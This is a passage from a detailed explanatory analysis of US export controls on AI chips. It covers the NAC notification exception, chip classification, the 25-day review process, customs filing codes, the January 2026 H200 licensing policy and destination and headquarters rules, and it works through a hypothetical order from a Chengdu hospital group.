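The association also proposed taking mass-market chips out of 3A090 entirely. It modelled the exclusion on an existing note for software that shops sell from stock without restriction and that customers install without much help. It argued that nobody can effectively control goods sold this way. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 would very likely qualify, and exporters would then file no notices for them. The argument is strong for single cards, which a traveller can carry in a suitcase, but weaker for an order of ten thousand, which a notice is good at revealing. An exclusion based on how shops sell a product would exempt large orders as well as small ones.

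### When the manufacturer has to assume the worst

For some exporters, the burden is now reversed. Most chip designers own no factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, and often use a separate company to package and test the finished dies. A foundry may not know what a customer's chip is for, and the customer may have reason to lie about it.

Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry or packaging company that exports certain advanced logic chips must presume they are 3A090.a chips designed or marketed for data centers unless it can overcome that presumption. Federal Register (2026) describes three ways to do so, which involve approved chip designers, approved packaging companies, or designers that meet the criteria for "authorized" status. According to Morrison Foerster,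 the November 2026 rule narrowed the options for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

The presumption covers both parts of NAC's exclusion, performance and purpose. A phone chip from an unknown designer can therefore be ineligible for NAC until the manufacturer overcomes the presumption, even though its actual performance would put it outside 3A090.

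### Servers, boards and the ".z" entries

An exporter classifies a computer or circuit board by the performance of each chip in it, not by their combined performance. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components containing chips "any of which meets or exceeds" the 3A090 limits. A server with eight L40s has a combined TPP of 23,168, but each chip has a TPP of only 2,896, so the server stays in the band. If the builder replaces one L40 with an L40S, the whole server needs a license.

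At first, paragraph 4A090.a covered products with the more powerful chips, but 4A090.b, where products with 3A090.b chips would naturally belong, was empty. In December 2023, BIS told exporters to check those products against NAC's requirements anyway and promised to fix the text. By June 2026, Holland & Knight listed 4A090.b among the current entries.

Putting a gaming card into a server can change whether its export needs a license. NAC excludes any "item" that is for data centers and meets the parameters of 3A090.a, and when a company exports a server, the item is the server. On a plain reading, a rack server full of RTX 4090s therefore needs a license, while the same cards in retail boxes or in a gaming PC need only a notice. A buyer in China could import the cards and assemble the servers there, so this distinction adds little protection unless BIS scrutinizes large orders of cards.

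A product in one of the ".z" paragraphs must satisfy two sets of controls. For example, a server with strong encryption belongs in 5A002, an entry for information security equipment, and becomes 5A002.z if it contains a chip that reaches the 3A090 levels. BIS confirmed that such a server must meet the requirements of both NAC and License Exception ENC, the exception for encryption products, which can require a separate classification request.

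The original ".z" paragraphs did not distinguish products eligible for NAC from products that needed a license. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked for subdivisions that matched the chips inside the products, and BIS appears to have agreed. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) gives 5A002.z.1.a as an example classification for products containing ".a" chips. A customs officer or freight company can now see from the final letter which chip paragraph a product belongs to, but not whether a ".a" product is for data centers.

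### High-bandwidth memory

In December 2024, BIS added a third paragraph to 3A090, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory sold separately, through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). This memory is almost certainly not eligible for NAC. A memory stack does no processing, so it has no TPP or performance density for an exporter to put in a notice, and the December 2024 rule gave this memory its own license exception. The 2024 wording of section 740.8 covered "any item classified in ECCN 3A090", but that wording predates paragraph c.

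When memory is already in a package with a processor, however, the exporter classifies the package by its processor. The A30 and MI210 both contain high-bandwidth memory and are in the notification band.

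## How does an exporter notify the government, and what happens in the 25 days?

Suppose a California company builds a data-center card around the hypothetical chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a performance density of 5. A hospital group in Chengdu orders 100 cards at $6,000 each to analyze medical scans and expects to buy another 300 over the following year. The card is in the notification band, so the company can ship without a license if it notifies BIS and BIS does not object.

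Section 740.8 sets out the procedure, and BIS's guidance page explains how to fill in the form. The rule of November 19, 2026 may have changed some details of the section's November 2024 text. But Morrison Foerster reports that the rule restored earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so the 2024 procedure is probably mostly unchanged.

### Before the company files

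The exporter needs a written purchase order before it ships under NAC. This probably keeps companies from sending stock to China in the hope of finding buyers there. Commercial samples don't need a purchase order, so the company can send the hospital group two cards to try first, but it still has to notify BIS and wait.

The company needs the purchase order only by the time it exports, so on a plain reading it could file the notice while still negotiating. However, when BIS explained its April 2024 revision of section 740.8, it mentioned in passing "the purchase order submitted to BIS", although the list of required information does not include one. It would be sensible to have the order ready in case an official asks for it.

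The company also has to check the buyer and the use. NAC removes the license requirement that applies because of what the card is and where it is going. It does not remove most of the requirements in part 744 of the EAR, which cover particular buyers and uses, or those in part 746, which cover embargoes and sanctions. The one exception in section 740.8 concerns Chinese-owned companies in certain other countries. For example, part 744 requires a license for chips that will go into a supercomputer in China, so the company could not use NAC if the hospital group were buying the cards for one, however low their performance.

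The 2023 version of the section also explicitly barred the use of NAC for military end uses and end users. BIS deleted that bar in April 2024 because it considered them already covered by the general reference to parts 744 and 746. In the same revision, it deleted a reminder that NAC does not exempt exporters from rules based on their "knowledge" of a prohibited use, because the reminder was in a paragraph about BIS's actions and did not describe one. Those rules still apply under part 744. If the company learns in the fourth week that the hospital group plans to pass the cards to a weapons laboratory, it cannot ship them, whatever BIS has told it.

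### The form

The company files the notice through SNAP-R (Simplified Network Applications Processing Redesign), the online system that exporters also use for license applications. BIS began accepting NAC notices there in November 2023, the month the exception took effect, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement*.

Because the notice uses the license application form, an exporter selects "Export License Application" and a reexporter selects "Re-Export License Application". The original regulation required them to mark the type of application as "other", as exporters had done with the computer notices of 1998. In *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, BIS told them to mark "export" or "reexport" instead, and it later changed the regulation to match. The letters "NAC" in block 9 therefore distinguish the notice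 from an ordinary license application.

For the Chengdu order, the main entries might look like this:

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Block 5, type of application | Export |
| Block 9, special purpose | NAC |
| Block 16, purchaser | The hospital group |
| Block 18, ultimate consignee | A hosting company in Chengdu that will run the servers |
| Block 19, end user | The hospital group |
| Block 21, specific end use | Analysis of medical scans |
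| Blocks 22 and 23, items and total value | One model of card, ECCN 4A090; 400 units; $2,400,000 |
| Technical information | TPP 4,000; performance density 5; the card's data sheet |

The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user is the party that will use them. They are often the same company, but here the hospital group is the end user and the consignee is the hosting company that rents it space. If the hosting company wanted to rent spare cards to its other customers, it would be an end user too, and the single notice would no longer describe the deal accurately.

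BIS uses the technical information to check that the card is eligible. The data sheet matters little for this card, because its specifications fall within the band even if it is treated as a data-center product. The data sheet would matter much more for a gaming card with a TPP above 4,800.

BIS limits each notice to six items and recommends including only one model number. It does not explain the recommendation, but a notice for one model is easier to review, and a question about one card can't delay five others. Each notice can also have only one ultimate consignee and one end user, so an exporter selling the same card to three hospital groups would need three notices.

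BIS returns a notice "without action" if it names more than one ultimate consignee or end user. The guidance does not define the phrase, which comes from ordinary licensing, where it means officials send an application back without granting or refusing it. The company would then have neither a clearance nor a finding that it needs a license, and would have to correct the notice and refile. The new notice would presumably get its own 25 days, so if BIS returned the first one on day 20 and the company refiled the same day, the total wait would be 45 days.

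BIS also does not allow a distributor to be a party to the notice. This fits the rest of the form, since distributors buy cards to resell and often can't name the eventual users, but it is awkward for makers that normally sell through distributors. It is not entirely clear whether the ban covers a distributor that is itself the exporter. An American wholesaler selling directly to the hospital group, for example, could name the end user as easily as the manufacturer could. BIS probably meant the ban for intermediaries on the buyer's side, because it comes directly after the limits on consignees and end users, but BIS did not say so.

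These limits ensure that BIS knows who is supposed to receive and use the cards on arrival, but they do less to control later transfers. A related exception, ACA, authorizes transfers within China without notice if there is a written purchase order and no license requirement under part 744 or 746. The hospital group could therefore resell the cards to another eligible Chinese company without notifying BIS.

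### The clock

BIS's 25 calendar days start when SNAP-R registers the notice, which may be later than the day the company submits it. The company can find the registration date in STELA, the System for Tracking Export License Applications. If it submits the notice on March 1 and SNAP-R registers it on March 3, BIS has until March 28.

On a plain reading of the regulation, BIS has at most 25 days to respond, and the exporter probably cannot ship sooner even if BIS answers early. The regulation separately requires the exporter to give notice at least 25 calendar days before the export, and it makes no exception for notices that BIS clears sooner. BIS may confirm the outcome by email, telephone, fax or courier, as well as through STELA.

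Three events stop the clock:

- a lapse in appropriations, meaning that Congress has not funded the agency
- a catastrophic event, such as extreme weather that disrupts government services
- a failure of the processing system that lasts several days

BIS added this list in April 2024. The first event can add weeks to the wait. The government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, lasted 43 days, so under this rule a notice that SNAP-R had registered just before it could have taken 68 days.

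The list does not include questions from reviewers. In ordinary licensing, the clock stops for several other reasons, including a pre-license check, in which US officials look into a buyer abroad before BIS decides. A NAC notice has no such pause. If a reviewer wanted a visit to the hosting company in Chengdu, it would have to happen within the 25 days. Otherwise BIS would have to clear the sale without it or require a license. A short deadline helps exporters when officials have no doubts about a sale, but it may also lead officials to require licenses more often when they only want to know more.

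### Who reviews the notice

BIS reviews notices with other agencies. Albanese referred to BIS's "interagency export control partners" in the memo to the White House budget office but did not name them. They are very likely the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which review ordinary license applications with Commerce under a 1995 executive order. The same three departments helped review the computer notices of 1998.

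For a license application, the executive order gives the departments 30 days from receipt to send Commerce a recommendation, which is longer than the whole NAC period. The order also has a procedure for settling disagreements, with appeals to more senior officials. Section 740.8 doesn't mention disagreements, and it makes BIS responsible for the answer. In practice, an objection from any one agency may be enough to require a license, as it was in 1998, because requiring one is an easy way to move an unresolved dispute into a process with more time. But BIS has not published a rule to that effect.

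The reviewers can also look beyond the technical limits. In the NAC section of its *2023 Frequently Asked Questions* (December 2023), BIS wrote that it would "require a license application for any notifications that raise concerns", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024). BIS gave the type of item, the quantity, the end user and the end use as examples of possible sources of concern, so there may be other grounds.

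For the Chengdu order, the type of item is the simplest part to review. Reviewers would probably spend more time on whether 400 cards is a believable number for analyzing scans, who owns the hosting company, and whether the hospital group has ties to the military. The exporter can help by explaining the workload in the notice, but it can't calculate the outcome in advance the way it can calculate TPP, because Section 740.8 doesn't say how much concern is enough to rule out the exception.

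### What BIS may answer, and what silence means

BIS can tell the company at any point in the 25 days that the sale needs a license. If BIS has not contacted the company, STELA is supposed to show on the twenty-fifth day after registration whether the company can use NAC. If it can, STELA provides a confirmation number. Otherwise, the company must apply for a license to continue with the sale.

The company can't treat silence as permission. If BIS hasn't called or emailed by March 28, the company has to check STELA, which may still show a refusal. The regulation does not cover the case where STELA shows nothing on the twenty-fifth day. The safest reading is that the company must keep waiting, because it needs a confirmation number for its customs filing and doesn't have one.

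Under the October 2023 version of the regulation, BIS would notify exporters if they could use NAC. In April 2024, BIS changed the wording so that it would instead inform exporters if a license was required, and described this as a correction and clarification. The revised text goes on to provide for the STELA result and the confirmation number, so exporters still need a positive answer, even though the new sentence, read alone, suggests they can ship unless BIS objects.

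### The number and the customs filing

Suppose STELA clears the sale on March 28. The company receives a number made up of the letter A and six digits. Before the cards leave the United States, the company or its freight agent enters this number in the Automated Export System (AES), the government's online system for export declarations.

Each kind of export authorization has its own code in AES. The code for NAC is C67, which dates from March 2024, four months after the exception took effect. *New BIS License Types C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68 (NAC)* (2024) tells filers to report C67 as the license code and put the A number in the license number block. It warns that they must follow these instructions to avoid "fatal errors", which cause AES to reject a declaration.

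If the company's card had encryption features that put it in 5A992.z, the filer would have to begin the description of the goods with ".z". AES accepts only the shorter code, 5A992, in the classification field, so the description shows customs officers that the product contains a controlled chip. Filers also have to declare ".z" products worth less than $2,500, as McClafferty and Mince noted in their account of the December 2023 answers. Without this requirement, a company could send single cards with no electronic record, because small shipments are often exempt from export declarations.

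A second code, C68, is for shipments of the same chips that need no notice. These shipments also fell under NAC at first, and the filer entered "NAC" where the A number would otherwise go. BIS moved them into ACA in April 2024, but the AES instructions still required "NAC" until August, when *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024) renamed the code and changed the required entry to "ACA".

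C67 makes it harder to export the goods without notifying BIS. An exporter that skipped the notice would have no A number to enter, and would have to invent one, use a false code or misdescribe the goods. This check is weaker for reexports. A company that sends the cards from Taiwan to Chengdu must also notify BIS, but it normally makes no AES declaration because the goods are not leaving the United States.

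### Later shipments

The company can fill the hospital group's later orders for the same card without another notice or 25-day wait, as long as they stay within the total quantity and dollar value it stated. BIS lets exporters base those totals on estimates of future sales, so the company could list 400 cards when it had a purchase order for only 100. It still needs a purchase order for every shipment.

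Either limit, the number of cards or their total dollar value, can run out first. The first 100 cards use $600,000 of the $2,400,000 in the notice. If the price then rises to $7,000 per card, the remaining $1,800,000 covers only 257 of the remaining 300 cards, and the company has to file again for the other 43. It also has to file again if the hospital group wants a different card or a different hospital group places an order.

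An estimate that leaves some room for growth and price increases would avoid some of these repeat notices, but too high an estimate is risky because quantity is one of the things BIS considers. A notice for 5,000 cards to a buyer that has ordered 100 could raise a concern that a notice for 400 would not.

Section 740.8 sets no expiry date for a clearance. The hospital group could buy its last cards years after the review, even if its ownership or work had changed. The company would still have to check parts 744 and 746 before each shipment, and BIS can suspend or revoke any license exception without notice. But BIS does not have to review the buyer again until the cleared totals are used up. The AES instructions require the A number but mention no check on how much of the total remains, so the company should keep its own count.

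### Notice or approval?

Although NAC is called a notification, for the exporter it works as an approval procedure with a deadline. If BIS does nothing, the sale can't go ahead, because AES requires a number that only BIS can issue. The 1998 computer procedure was a true notification, since it allowed the sale if officials didn't act.

According to the December 2023 answers, BIS can require a license even for a chip that meets every technical condition. A company with correct figures therefore can't count on clearance, which also suggests that the notice has to do more than show that a chip meets published limits.

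The official terms for the number are inconsistent. Section 740.8 calls it a "confirmation number", which suits a notice, while BIS's filing instructions call it an "authorization number" and describe successful notices as "approved". The regulation has more legal weight than the instructions, so its wording is the best argument for calling NAC a notice, although the regulation also requires exporters to get the number.

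NAC still differs from a license in ways that matter to the company. BIS has to answer within 25 days unless the clock stops. If the answer is no, the company can still apply for a license. If the answer is yes, the company bears more of the responsibility than it would with a license, because it has to meet all of the exception's conditions itself. For example, if it had used the wrong die area and the card's true density were 6, the card would fall under 3A090.a and would never have been eligible, and a confirmation number based on the wrong figure would probably be a poor defense.

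The company's contract with the hospital group should make delivery depend on receiving the A number. A clause promising delivery 25 days after the notice would treat NAC as a waiting period and could put the company in breach if BIS required a license.

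## What follows if the government says a license is required?

If BIS answers that the Chengdu sale needs a license, the company has to file an application itself, whereas in 1998 an objection automatically turned a computer notice into a license application. From November 2023 to January 2026, BIS's review policy gave the company very little chance of approval. Its chances have been better since then, but only if it ships from the United States and meets a long list of conditions.

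### The presumption of denial

BIS could still grant a license despite the presumption of denial, but a company that had just failed under NAC was in a poor position to apply for one. Officials had already reviewed the buyer, the quantity and the use, and something had worried them. BIS would now review the same sale again, this time starting from the presumption that it should refuse.

The chip's modest performance didn't much improve the applicant's chances either. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) notes that the November 2023 license requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau covered both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Once a mid-range card lost its exception, an application to export it faced the same presumption as one for an H100.

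BIS later acknowledged that the policy discouraged companies from applying. When BIS relaxed the policy in January 2026, it predicted 100 more license applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when officials judge each case on its facts.

### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is a data-center chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. BIS implemented the licensing part of the announcement in a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the change as a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case licensing "with strict conditions".

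The new policy covers exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau if the chip has

- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

DRAM is the working memory that holds an AI model while the chip runs it, and DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between that memory and the chip. Bandwidth matters most when a trained model is being used to answer questions, because the chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly and often waits for the data.

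The H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. BIS's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits just high enough to include it. The policy sets no minimum for either measure, and BIS wrote that it also covers "less advanced chips". It does not consider performance density.

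To get case-by-case review, the applicant has to provide certifications and supporting evidence on these points:

- It has sold the product in the United States. The applicant reports how many units it has shipped to commercial customers there, along with the product's specifications and any changes to them since launch.
- Exports to China will not delay American customers' orders for any of the applicant's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
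- The total TPP of the product exported to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch.
- An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States will test every shipment there before export. It may test a sample that it chooses from each batch.
- The sale is not for military or weapons uses, and no party to it is on the Entity List.
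- The buyer has physical security and screens its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips over the internet. The applicant also lists any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries.

A cloud company that buys the chips also may not transfer model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) to end users not disclosed in the application unless BIS agrees. BIS reverts to a presumption of denial if the application includes neither the certification nor a commitment to supply it before export.

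The 400 cards in the Chengdu order have a combined TPP of 400 × 4,000 = 1,600,000. To meet the volume limit, the company must already have shipped cards with at least twice that TPP in the United States, which is 3,200,000, or 800 of the same cards. If it had sold only 600 there, it could export no more than 300. Cards that other Chinese customers had bought would reduce that number further, apparently including those shipped under NAC, because the limit counts all exports, not just licensed ones.

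A product made only for China, such as Nvidia's H20, can't meet this condition, because the limit is half of US sales and it has none. The H20 has needed a license since 2025. The limit is also difficult for server builders and wholesalers, which may not know how many of the chips the manufacturer has sold in either country.

BIS was less clear about new chips. Its summary limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the conditions in the regulation itself do not include that date. A chip launched in March 2026 might therefore qualify under the regulation but not under the summary, and an exporter would need to ask BIS.

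A license application takes much more work than a notice. BIS estimated that the 100 additional applications would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes each. That is hardly enough time to write a supply analysis, describe the buyer's security and list its remote users.

### How the tariff fits in

A 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips took effect on the same day. It can also collect money from sales to China, because foundries in Taiwan make most of these chips, and a chip made abroad has to enter the United States for laboratory testing before an exporter can send it to China under the new policy. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) concludes that chips brought in for testing would presumably incur the tariff.

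Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities AI Semiconductors* treats the two measures as jointly carrying out Trump's announcement. It adds that chips imported to support the American technology supply chain are exempt from the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government collects the money at import.

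Customs officers calculate a tariff on a chip's value at import, so it can differ from a share of the revenue from its sale. If a company declared a chip at $20,000 and sold it in China for $30,000, a $5,000 tariff would be 25 percent of the declared value but about 17 percent of the sale price.

It is less certain that a chip in the notification band would incur the tariff. Morgan Lewis writes that the tariff applies to semiconductors "with the same performance thresholds" as the licensing rule, and every band chip discussed so far is below those thresholds, which suggests that the tariff would cover them. But the tariff has its own technical limits, which appear to be narrow ranges around the H200 and MI325X. If so, a weaker card would go through the laboratory without incurring the tariff. An exporter should check those limits before quoting a price.

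### Can a refused exporter use the new policy?

A company can still apply for a license to export from the United States after BIS turns down its notice, and the application can get case-by-case review if the chip is below the two performance limits. That review policy is in section 742.6(b)(10)(iii) of the EAR, which eCFR's *Regional stability* gives as it stood on June 8, 2026. The policy applies to every product that needs a license under paragraph (a)(6)(iii) of the same section, and nothing in it excludes a company because BIS has already turned down its notice. Both halves of the notification band are on that list. Part (A) includes 3A090.a, which covers the most powerful gaming cards, and part (B) includes 3A090.b, which covers the weaker data-center chips.

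Whether the company should apply for a license depends on why BIS refused. If officials thought 400 cards were too many for analyzing scans, the company could ask for 100 or document the workload better. If they believed the hosting company worked for the Chinese military, the license application would probably fail too, because the applicant would have to certify that no military user was involved.

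A reexport from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial, whether the chip is an H200 or a mid-range card. The case-by-case policy covers only "exports", and the same paragraph applies the presumption to all other applications for exports, reexports and transfers to China. BIS confirmed in its explanation that the policy for reexports and exports from abroad "remains a presumption of denial".

The distinction gives a refused reexporter a reason to change its route. Suppose the company's cards are in a warehouse near Taipei when BIS says the sale needs a license. If the company applies to send them straight to Chengdu, BIS will normally refuse. But if it first ships them to the United States, has a laboratory test them and applies to export them from there to the same hospital group, BIS will judge the application on its facts.

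Whether the presumption applies also depends on the buyer's location. If a Chinese company wants the cards for a subsidiary outside China and Macau, the presumption applies even if the cards ship from California.

BIS's rule of November 19, 2026 amends section 742.6, so exporters need to check the current wording. The rule's summary doesn't mention withdrawing the January policy, which suggests that the policy still stands.

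### An H200 and an L40 side by side

Nvidia's L40 is a typical 3A090.b product. The H200 has about five and a half times its TPP and memory bandwidth. For an export from the United States to China, the two compare as follows:

| | H200 | L40 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,896 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 864 GB/s |
| What the exporter files first | License application | NAC notice |
| Fixed limit on volume | Half of US shipments, by TPP | None, though BIS considers the quantity |
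| Proof of sufficient US supply | Required | Not required |
| Laboratory test in the United States | Every shipment | Not required |
| Evidence of the buyer's security and customer screening | Required | Not required |
| List of certain remote users | Required | Not required |
| If BIS is not satisfied | It refuses the license | It requires a license application |

If BIS refuses the L40 notice, the right-hand column no longer applies, and the exporter has to meet all the conditions for the H200 to get the same case-by-case review. The rule has no shorter list of conditions for weaker chips, so a hospital group buying 400 mid-range cards has to document its security and remote users just as a cloud company buying 40,000 H200s does.

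### Is this ordering consistent?

In 2023, BIS worried that a rich buyer could train large AI systems on many weaker chips. That buyer can now seek H200s, and would have good reason to prefer them because it would need fewer chips and fewer connections between them. If officials are willing to consider 10,000 H200s for a Chinese cloud company, 400 L40s for a hospital group add very little to China's computing power. On this view, BIS should have relaxed the controls on the weaker chips first.

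The government's case for selling H200s seems to support the same conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that allowing the sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Sales of L40s would help American companies in the same way, at less risk.

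But case-by-case review doesn't guarantee approval, and for exports from the United States, the more powerful H200 has to pass more checks than the L40 at nearly every stage.

The two procedures also address different dangers. BIS wrote that the January conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect American users' supply of factory capacity. Both aims depend on how many chips are sold in total, so a limit on volume makes sense. A NAC notice is more useful for finding one bad buyer among many acceptable ones. A weapons laboratory that couldn't pass the screening for H200s might try to buy a few hundred L40s or gaming cards instead. Those chips would add little to China's total computing power, but officials would still have good reason to stop the sale.

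This is a good argument for keeping the notice after January 2026, but a weaker one for applying every H200 condition to a mid-range chip that BIS has refused. If the problem was the buyer, officials should decide based on evidence about the buyer, and figures on American factory capacity would not help them.

The ordering is hardest to defend for reexports. An exporter in California can get case-by-case review for H200s, while a distributor in Taiwan that has failed to clear a shipment of L40s, a weaker chip, faces a presumption of denial. BIS's preference for exports from the United States makes sense for H200s, because a laboratory there can verify chips that are close to the performance limits and the government can collect its tariff. But the TPP limit of 21,000 is more than seven times the L40's TPP. A laboratory could still catch someone shipping the faster L40S as an L40, but a qualified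 laboratory in Taiwan could too. BIS could remove the anomaly by offering case-by-case review for chips in the notification band wherever the shipment starts.

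## For which destinations and buyers is notice required?

The Chengdu order needs a notice because the cards are going to China. The same cards could go to a hospital in Hanoi without one, but a shipment to an office in Singapore would need one if the office's parent company were Chinese. An exporter must therefore check both where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. BIS has changed these rules several times since 2023, and its rule of November 19, 2026 leaves some doubt about how band chips can be shipped to buyers in Malaysia and four other countries.

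### The original arrangement

In October 2023, BIS extended the license requirement for AI chips, which had covered China and Macau, to all of Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for a few countries that also belong to more trusted groups, such as Israel (D:4). NAC covered the same destinations, so an exporter could use it to ship a mid-range chip to Vietnam (D:1), Saudi Arabia (D:4) or China (all three groups). But exporters had to give notice for only some of these destinations.

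The regulation required notice for Macau and every destination in Country Group D:5, which is also how National Law Review summarized it in 2023. Some BIS documents describe the rule this way, but others mention only China and Macau, probably as shorthand, since China is by far the largest market in D:5.

The difference matters for a buyer in Lebanon or Iraq, for example. Both countries are in D:5, so an exporter that relied on the shorter version would have shipped without the required notice. It matters less for Iran or North Korea, because part 746 of the EAR requires a license for those countries anyway and NAC does not remove that requirement.

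Countries also move in and out of D:5. The White House announced in October 2025 that the United States had lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia, and BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, according to the Federal Register. Cambodia is also in D:1, so AI chips sent there still needed authorization, but exporters of band chips no longer had to give notice.

### NAC and ACA

At first, exporters to Hanoi and Chengdu both used NAC, but only the exporter to Chengdu had to notify BIS. On April 4, 2024, BIS kept the name NAC for the procedure that requires notice and named the other ACA. According to JD Supra's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations*, NAC now covers exports to Macau and Country Group D:5, and ACA covers exports to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, except Macau.

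China is in D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5, so D:5 has to take priority. Otherwise an exporter to China could choose ACA and avoid the notice.

ACA works like an ordinary license exception: BIS treats the exporter's use of it as a certification that the exporter has met its conditions.

The split changed little for exporters, most of whom needed a notice afterwards only if they had needed one before. Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor* (2024) describes the split as clarifying NAC's scope and creating ACA. The same rule also tightened the wording for Chinese companies abroad. BIS (2024) added companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, "wherever located", to section 740.2(a)(9)(ii), which lists the few exceptions exporters may use for advanced chips. A seller to a Chinese company's Singapore office therefore could not avoid NAC by using a more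 generous exception elsewhere in the regulations.

### The headquarters test

In 2023, BIS also began requiring a license when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Otherwise, a Chinese company could avoid the requirement by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. If the subsidiary buys a band chip, the exporter can use NAC instead of getting a license, but it must notify BIS even though the chip never goes to China.

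Suppose a Singapore company orders 200 L40s. It is owned by a Cayman Islands holding company, which is owned by a company headquartered in Shenzhen. Neither Singapore nor the Cayman Islands is in D:5, but the ultimate parent is in China, so the exporter needs to give notice. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) warns exporters not to rely only on the recipient's location.

The test applies in addition to the destination rule. A band chip sent to an American company's Shanghai office still needs a notice because it is going to China, even though the office has no Chinese parent.

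Some ownership structures are harder to classify. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese company and a Malaysian company may have no single ultimate parent. A company that began in Beijing and moved its head office to Singapore may still have most of its managers and engineers in China. The test depends on headquarters and parent companies, so the founders' nationality should not matter, but an exporter would need evidence that the move was real. In doubtful cases, filing a notice is a fairly easy precaution, since the exporter can explain the ownership and get an answer within 25 days.

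Section 740.8 makes an exception to part 744 for Chinese-owned companies in other countries because BIS originally put the headquarters requirement in section 744.23(a)(3). Without the exception, NAC could not have covered those companies.

### Transfers inside China

Under the EAR, an in-country transfer is a change in an item's end user or end use within the same foreign country. NAC covers only exports and reexports, while ACA covers transfers within China, so the hospital group in Chengdu could resell its cards there without notifying BIS.

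A sale from Shenzhen to Hong Kong also counts as a transfer within China. But Macau is a separate destination, so a sale from Zhuhai to Macau is a reexport and needs a notice.

ACA does not authorize a transfer to a military user or a company on the Entity List. But the seller has to identify those buyers itself, and officials who cleared the first buyer may never learn about the second buyer.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule changed

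BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, replaced these destination rules with worldwide ones. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three tiers of countries. The first would be exempt from licensing, the second would have a presumption of approval, and the third, which includes China, would face a presumption of denial.

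The new worldwide license requirement applied to 3A090.a, 4A090.a and the corresponding ".z" products, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), so it covered only some of the chips in the notification band. A seller would have needed an authorization to send a shop in Berlin an RTX 4090, a gaming card classified under 3A090.a, but not an L40, a data-center card classified under 3A090.b. BIS probably also extended ACA to many more destinations because, without a usable exception, every retail shipment of an RTX 4090 to Europe would have needed a license.

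The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters generally did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so in practice sellers could keep supplying the Berlin shop without a license.

### The guidance of May 31, 2026

BIS explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the headquarters test, the requirement for ".a" items, from section 744.23 to section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement. Because BIS's policy was not to enforce the worldwide requirement, an exporter could argue that a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could now receive 3A090.a chips without a license or notice.

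BIS rejected that argument on May 31, 2026. It reasoned that the headquarters requirement dated from November 2023, so a decision not to enforce the 2025 rule did not suspend the requirement. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) similarly concludes that the requirement remained in force after BIS moved it to another section. Within the notification band, the doubt had concerned powerful gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 but not the L40, because BIS had moved only the requirement for ".a" items.

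The guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using, storing or servicing chips that had already arrived, at least until further notice. But this did not authorize new shipments.

The guidance was less clear about countries such as Vietnam, which are in D:1 or D:4 but not D:5. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* describes the non-enforcement policy as covering ".a" items sent anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, except to companies headquartered in those places. On that reading, BIS was not enforcing the license requirement for exports to a Vietnamese company in Vietnam. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) says only that destinations outside D:1, D:4 and D:5 could generally receive advanced chips without a license, which implies that exports to Vietnam still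 needed one. Covington's reading fits the history better, because the D:1 and D:4 requirements also dated from 2023. The disagreement made little difference for band chips, because ACA let exporters ship them to Vietnam without a license or notice.

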